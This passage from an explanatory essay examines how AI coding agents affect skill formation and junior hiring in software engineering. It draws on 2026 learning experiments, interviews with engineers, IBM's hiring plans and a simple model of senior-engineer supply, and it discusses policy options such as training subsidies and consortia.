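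In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited their code, and the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The students with the agent built a better game faster but understood their own code much less. When everyone then had to extend their game without the agent, those who had used it did little better than the others, even though they had started with better code. With the agent, weaker students submitted work as accurate as that of stronger students, so a manager looking only at the finished work couldn't tell them apart.

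The evidence is mixed. An earlier study cited by Bergh and Vassar found no significant effect of AI on what beginners learning Python retained. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study a topic such as gene editing and write an essay. Those who could use AI scored 7.2 points higher on a test without it, and were still 3.9 points ahead a week later. Students who used AI mainly as a tutor kept their advantage, while the gains faded for those who had it write the essay.

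These findings are compatible. Writing an essay was only one way to learn about gene editing, and AI freed time for reading. Programmers, however, practice by writing and fixing code. An experiment on patent lawyers that Contractor and Reyes cite suggests that experience also matters. Senior lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting tool, but junior lawyers didn't.

These experiments all lasted hours or days, but engineers take years to become senior. Longer comparisons are difficult. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the same students scored much higher on assignments with AI available than on supervised exams without it, but that the gap can't be attributed to AI because assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing.

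Experienced people may lose skills as well. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After their clinics introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted procedures in which they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. If engineers similarly become worse at judging code after they stop writing it, even a constant number of senior engineers would provide less expertise.

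### What seniors and students say

For *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, Yu and Moon (2026) interviewed six senior engineers and eight people they call juniors about these changes. The interviews took place in South Korea in March 2026 and lasted about 50 minutes each. South Korea is a useful place to study them because workers there have adopted AI quickly and the big technology companies have largely stopped recruiting graduates in yearly groups.

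Most of the seniors said they now gave AI work they would once have given to juniors. A startup founder had let many juniors go in late 2025 and noticed no effect. He asked, "What can a junior engineer do better than a 100,000-won Claude subscription?" He had begun his own career doing junior work, and he thought nobody had solved the problem of who would become the next seniors.

The students felt they were learning less from failure. One got the same grade in two similar courses but thought he had learned much more in the one where he couldn't rely on AI. He had tried to do assignments himself, but marks were relative, so he gave up when classmates using ChatGPT got nearly perfect scores. Such pressure makes it hard to leave the choice of whether to use AI to individuals, even when they know they learn less with it.

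One senior disagreed, saying that juniors at his large company still did much the same work, only with AI. Yu and Moon suggest that companies with formal training programmes may protect junior work better than startups do, but one interview can't establish that.

The study helps explain how training might break down, but it can't show how common this is. Yu and Moon recruited participants through their own contacts. All eight juniors were students or recent graduates who hadn't yet started work, so the study contains no first-hand accounts of what junior engineers learn on the job.

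### Companies that say they are hiring more juniors

In February 2026, IBM's head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said the company would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for software developers (Axios, *IBM plans to triple entry-level hiring this year because of AI*, 2026). She agreed that AI could do most of the entry-level jobs of two or three years earlier, and said IBM had therefore rewritten them. She predicted that the most successful companies in three to five years will be those that "doubled down on entry-level hiring in this environment" (Fortune, 2026).

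For employers, the training argument makes most sense if they expect to keep the people they train. Now may also be a good time to recruit, since other companies are turning capable graduates away.

IBM confirms on its website that it plans to triple entry-level hiring, but that doesn't show that the hiring happened. The company declined to give hiring figures, according to PYMNTS's *IBM to Triple Entry-Level Hiring as AI Rewrites Junior Roles*, so outsiders can't tell whether tripling means hundreds of people or thousands, or whether IBM is on course. Salesforce has given a figure of 1,000 graduates, but that is also a plan and doesn't show how many it has hired.

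If both companies kept their word, they would show that large employers can find uses for juniors, but the field as a whole could still be cutting back. The payroll gap between exposed and less exposed young workers was still widening in June 2026, four months after IBM's announcement.

### Could the shortage solve itself?

Economists would expect a shortage of senior engineers to raise their pay. More people would then want to become senior engineers, and current ones would retire later. In the hypothetical field, if higher pay cut the yearly loss of seniors from 7% to 5%, their number would settle at 84 instead of 60.

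Higher pay is slow to increase the supply of senior engineers, however, because training takes so long. If employers go back to hiring 12 juniors a year in year six, when the number of seniors begins to fall, that number keeps falling for another six years, to 86. Ten years later it is only 93. Higher senior pay also gives rivals more reason to poach, so it benefits trained engineers more than the companies that train them.

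Juniors could share the cost by accepting lower pay. In the shop's case, the graduate whose work is worth $50,000 and then $110,000 would cover the whole cost by taking $80,000 a year. Ide's novices can't do this because the best experts already pay them nothing, but software salaries are far above that limit. So far young developers' pay has held up, and employers seem to have hired fewer juniors at the usual salary instead.

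AI might also teach juniors faster, and some of the experiments support this, at least for people who use it as a tutor. But faster teaching alone wouldn't prevent a shortage. If juniors in the hypothetical field needed three years instead of six, three groups would become senior early, a one-time gain of 21 people. After that, the field would still gain only 4.2 seniors a year, because that number depends on how many juniors start and what share of them succeed. AI would have to raise that share from 60% to 100% to make up for the smaller intake.

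AI might also take over senior work before the cut in junior hiring reduces the number of senior engineers. If the field cut its intake in 2023, that number would start to fall in 2029, a year after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. Or AI could offset the decline by making the remaining seniors more productive. After ten years of decline, 79 seniors could do the work of 100 if each got 26% more done. Coding agents have already produced larger gains in pull requests, but much smaller ones in released software. If demand for software grows, a 26% gain wouldn't be enough.

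The possibility that AI will take over senior work is a serious reason to doubt that a shortage will come, but a weak reason to stop training juniors. If the field hired 12 juniors a year instead of seven, it would be paying 28 extra juniors after six years. At the earlier rates of $60 an hour for juniors and $120 for seniors, they would cost about 14% as much as the field's 100 seniors, before counting anything the juniors produce. The field will have wasted some of that money if AI takes over senior work, but otherwise it will have avoided a shortage that takes more than a decade to repair.

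The people hired bear a different risk. A graduate could spend six years becoming a senior engineer and then find that the job has disappeared, and the employer's saving on insurance would not help them.

### Paying for training

Companies that train juniors don't get the full benefit, so several proposals would spread the cost. Garicano points to Singapore's SkillsFuture scheme, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training in judgement. The shop would need a much smaller refund, since its loss of $80,000 over two years is a third of the graduate's pay.

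A subsidy for every junior would still be expensive, because it also pays for juniors whom employers would have hired anyway. If a subsidy of $80,000 per junior brought the hypothetical field's intake back from seven to 12, the government would pay for all 12 to add about five, or roughly $200,000 per additional junior. Paying only for hires above a company's recent average would be cheaper, but companies might then cut hiring for a while to lower the average.

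Garicano also suggests that competitors form consortia to share the cost of training. A company that loses an engineer to another member has had help paying for the training, and can recruit from the other members. Companies outside the consortium could still poach, so it would work best in a field with few large employers, such as AI, where the labs already hire from each other often.

Trainees could pay more of the cost of their training if they had the money. Kellogg Insight describes government grants or loans, and contracts in which trainees agree to work for lower pay after they finish. The contracts let the company that did the training keep the benefit, but they make it harder for a trainee to leave a bad employer.

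Ide's model suggests that policy should target juniors' access to good mentors rather than the number of junior jobs. He proposes subsidising junior positions that provide this access, along with public support for apprenticeships and residencies like those in medicine. He also mentions taxes or limits on tools that automate entry-level work, if evidence shows that a particular tool does more harm than good. This would be very hard to show for coding agents, since the same agent can write a junior's code and also explain it to them.

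Companies can do some of this without public money. One of the seniors Yu and Moon interviewed described how her team trains newcomers. Newcomers start by finding something as small as a missing full stop in a live product, and take the fix through review and release themselves. The tasks grow until the team asks them to find a problem and solve it. An agent could fix the full stop in seconds, but then the newcomer wouldn't learn how the company releases software.

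Retraining matters for experienced engineers too. Yu and Moon compare software with aviation, where the US regulator urges airlines to let pilots fly by hand so they keep the skill, and with nuclear power, where licensed operators must train regularly on simulators. Software companies could similarly have engineers fix some faults without agents. Airlines and power stations accept the lost time because an operator who has forgotten how to take over is dangerous. Most software companies face less severe consequences and no such rule, so they are likely to do this only if they think they will need those skills.
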